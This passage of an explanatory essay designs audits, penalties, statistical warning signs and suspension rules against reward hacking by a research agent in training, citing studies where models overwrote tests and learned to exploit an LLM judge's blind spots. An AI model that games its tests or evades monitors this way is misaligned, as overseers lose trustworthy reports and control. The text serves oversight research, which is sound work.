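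Some evidence suggests that false accusations can be rare. Huang and colleagues gave 102 honest pieces of work to a panel of three language models, which flagged none of them. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 3.6%. If the laboratory's audits wrongly flagged honest runs at that rate, auditing a quarter of all runs would flag about 0.9% of the honest ones.

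The laboratory chooses a penalty of 4. This is enough if the laboratory catches at least 16% of gamed runs, even if it wrongly accuses 2% of honest ones.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this kind of calculation in real training. The researchers trained a small language model on programming problems and left a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for running at all. They simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and deducted 3 points from any answer it flagged. Gaming the tests earned 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned about 1.25 after penalties for false flags. The simulated monitors suppressed gaming at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

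The simulated monitors had an advantage over real ones because their errors were random. A real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them. When an LLM judge was the monitor, 29% of gamed answers had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% when there was no monitor, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss answers like these. Wong and colleagues also compared four judges that performed about equally well before training. The more capable ones lost less accuracy once training began, so testing the judges beforehand was a poor guide to how accurate they would be during training.

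The catch rate in the calculation can therefore fall as the agent learns. If it drops from 20% to 10% while the penalty stays at 4, gaming earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, well above what honest work earns. To detect such a drop, the laboratory regularly adds gamed runs it has made itself to the audit queue and counts how many the auditors find. It also adds known honest runs to measure how often the auditors make false accusations.

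Raising the penalty much further is a poor substitute. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, light penalties didn't stop gaming, but heavy ones made the monitor such a large part of the reward that the model learned to evade it. Under one of the harshest settings, 40% of training runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

Two other changes would reduce the penalty needed. The first is to audit more. If the laboratory examined every run, still detecting 80% of gaming and wrongly accusing 4% of honest runs, gaming would earn 0.2 and honest work 0.29 before any penalty, so withholding the reward would be enough. The second is to give the agent easier problems. If honest work passed half the time instead of 30%, and the laboratory caught 20% of gamed runs without any false accusations, the penalty L would only need to exceed 1.5. Wong and colleagues similarly found that, without a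 monitor, gaming took over every training run on hard problems but only 60% of those on easier ones. A laboratory could start its agent on easy problems, but it would have to move on to harder ones if it hoped for discoveries.

New Zealand's Performance-Based Research Fund (PBRF) offers a precedent for the audits. The Tertiary Education Commission's *PBRF Audit Report 2012* lists 395 errors in the work that institutions submitted, 293 of which were publications from outside the assessment period. For the next round, auditors checked a random sample and also searched for publications with the wrong dates. KPMG's *Performance-Based Research Fund Audit Report* (2019) estimated that only about 1% of submissions contained an error. The laboratory should also combine the two methods, because a random sample shows how common gaming is and a targeted search finds more cases of a trick that auditors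 already know. However, the New Zealand audits mostly checked facts such as dates and authorship, which are much easier to verify than whether an experiment was fair.

The laboratory probably needs to audit far more than research on scientists might suggest. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of competing laboratories. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented the collapse in quality in 95% of simulations. Most of the benefit came from the assumption that an audit would also make the audited laboratory's "parents" and "children" more careful. But an agent in training learns mainly from the penalties it receives itself. If the laboratory training it caught only 2% of gamed runs, L would have to exceed 34.

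Auditors short of time should start near the end of the log, because in the gamed runs that Huang and colleagues examined, the first visible sign of gaming appeared a median of 71% of the way through.

### Signs to watch

Audits find individual cases, so the laboratory also needs figures that would show a change across hundreds of runs, even one caused by a kind of gaming that its auditors don't recognise.

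The most useful measure is the gap between the gain on the rewarded images and the gain on the held-out ones. Butler did something similar when she compared Australia's publication counts with where the papers appeared. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks that measured accuracy, the median gap was 25 percentage points in runs that the judges classed as reward hacking and half a point in the rest. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so part of this difference comes from how they classified the runs. Most runs not classed as reward hacking also did slightly worse on held-out data, so the laboratory should react to a growing gap rather than to any gap at all.

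A second figure tracks how varied the agent's experiments are, because British academics said that the REF discouraged them from entering new areas. The laboratory sorts experiments into families, such as changes to the network or to the training data, and calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is each family's share of the experiments. Four equally common families give an entropy of 2. If one family grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, entropy falls to 0.85, which is about as much variety as 1.8 equally common families would give. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy in this way and found that variety declined slightly while scores kept improving. For flattery, 98% of the methods used essentially the same approach. The agents may simply have settled on what worked, so a fall in entropy is a reason to read some logs, not proof of a fault.

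Results near the pass mark of 1.0 points can also reveal gaming. In Italy, professors who still had to meet the promotion thresholds increased their self-citations most. If nothing odd is happening, about as many runs should gain between 1.0 and 1.2 points as between 0.8 and 1.0. If 60 runs fell just above the mark and 20 just below it, chance alone would produce a split that uneven far less than once in a thousand times. There could still be an innocent reason, since an agent that stops working as soon as it expects to pass will also produce results just above the mark. Rewarding the size of the gain would remove the incentive to aim for the mark, but it would also reward lucky results more.

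Finally, the laboratory asks experts to compare pairs of experiments without seeing their scores, and checks how often they prefer the higher-scoring one. The h-index lost its correlation with scientific awards over many years before anyone reported it, and regular ratings should reveal a similar decline sooner. Agreement will probably be low from the start, since the LLM judge that Falck and colleagues used agreed with human experts on only about 60% of pairs. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% with reasonable confidence, the laboratory would need at least 200 pairs before the change and 200 after it. At the £150 per task that Falck and colleagues paid, the laboratory can afford this check every few months but not every week.

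### A comparison group

Any of these figures could change for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as the laboratory adding harder tasks or updating the software the agent uses. Butler handled the same problem by comparing Australian universities with research organisations not covered by the formula.

For a better comparison, the laboratory can train copies of the same starting model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, but reward them for completing and reporting a valid experiment, whatever the result. Suppose the average gap between rewarded and held-out gains rises from 0.1 to 0.9 points in the main group and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the comparison group. Most of the main group's 0.8-point increase then has some other cause, and the benchmark reward probably accounts for only about 0.3 points.

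Zhang trained pairs of small models that differed only in the tests used to reward them. One model in each pair was rewarded on the original three or so tests per task, and the other on the larger set. The weak tests inflated the first model's reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the second model did only 0.2 points better on held-out tasks, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had registered in advance as acceptable. Without that comparison, the inflated reward might have led readers to expect serious damage.

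The result doesn't mean weak tests are safe. On Wong and colleagues' hard problems, gaming took over every unmonitored run. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang's tests let through particular wrong programs the model was already writing, whereas overwriting the tests, once learned, works on any problem.

One pair of models isn't enough, because training runs differ by chance. On Wong and colleagues' easier problems, 40% of unmonitored runs never turned to gaming. A laboratory that trained a single model under similar conditions would have a 40% chance of seeing no gaming, but with three models the chance of seeing none would fall to about 6%. The main objection to this step is that training three models in each of the two groups costs six times as much as training one model.

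### When to suspend the reward

Before training, the laboratory sets a rule for when it will stop. Australia's failed attempt to drop its publication count shows how hard it is to remove a measure once people depend on it. A team whose project depends on rising scores would have the same reason to resist, so someone outside the team should apply the rule.

A rule that reacts to every unusual figure would stop training constantly. Suppose the laboratory checks its four signs ten times, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. If the signs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. If the laboratory waits until the same sign is abnormal at two successive checks, the chance falls to about 8%. It therefore adopts this rule:

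- Suspend the reward at once if the agent has altered the scorer or reached the held-out images.
- Suspend it if the auditors detect fewer than 64% of the gamed runs planted in the audit queue. Because the laboratory audits only a quarter of real runs, it would then be catching fewer than 16% of gamed ones, too few for the penalty to deter gaming.
- Suspend it if any of the four signs differs from the comparison group by more than the agreed amount at two successive checks.

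The expert ratings arrive too rarely for the last rule to work well, so the laboratory may have to act on a single bad rating.

Chen and colleagues stopped their runs after 48 hours or when scores levelled off, then scanned the logs for cheating. That worked for them, and no method they reported came from a flagged run. But the scores did not change their agents' weights. In the invented laboratory, each reward changes the agent's weights, so the agent could learn to cheat before a scan at the end of the run.

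After a suspension, the laboratory repairs the fault and returns to a version of the agent saved before the sign first appeared. Replacing the judge and continuing with the same agent would be riskier, because tricks learned against one judge can also work on others. In three of Wong and colleagues' training runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

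The suspension rule can also become a target. If the laboratory abandons every training run that sets off an alarm, it selects agents that don't set off alarms, and some of those may be gaming the reward in ways that the signs miss. Chen and colleagues kept one final test, a set of open-ended conversations with the trained model, that they didn't use to choose a method. The laboratory needs a similar test, such as one with a new image collection and a new group of experts, and should use it only once, after it has decided which agent to keep.
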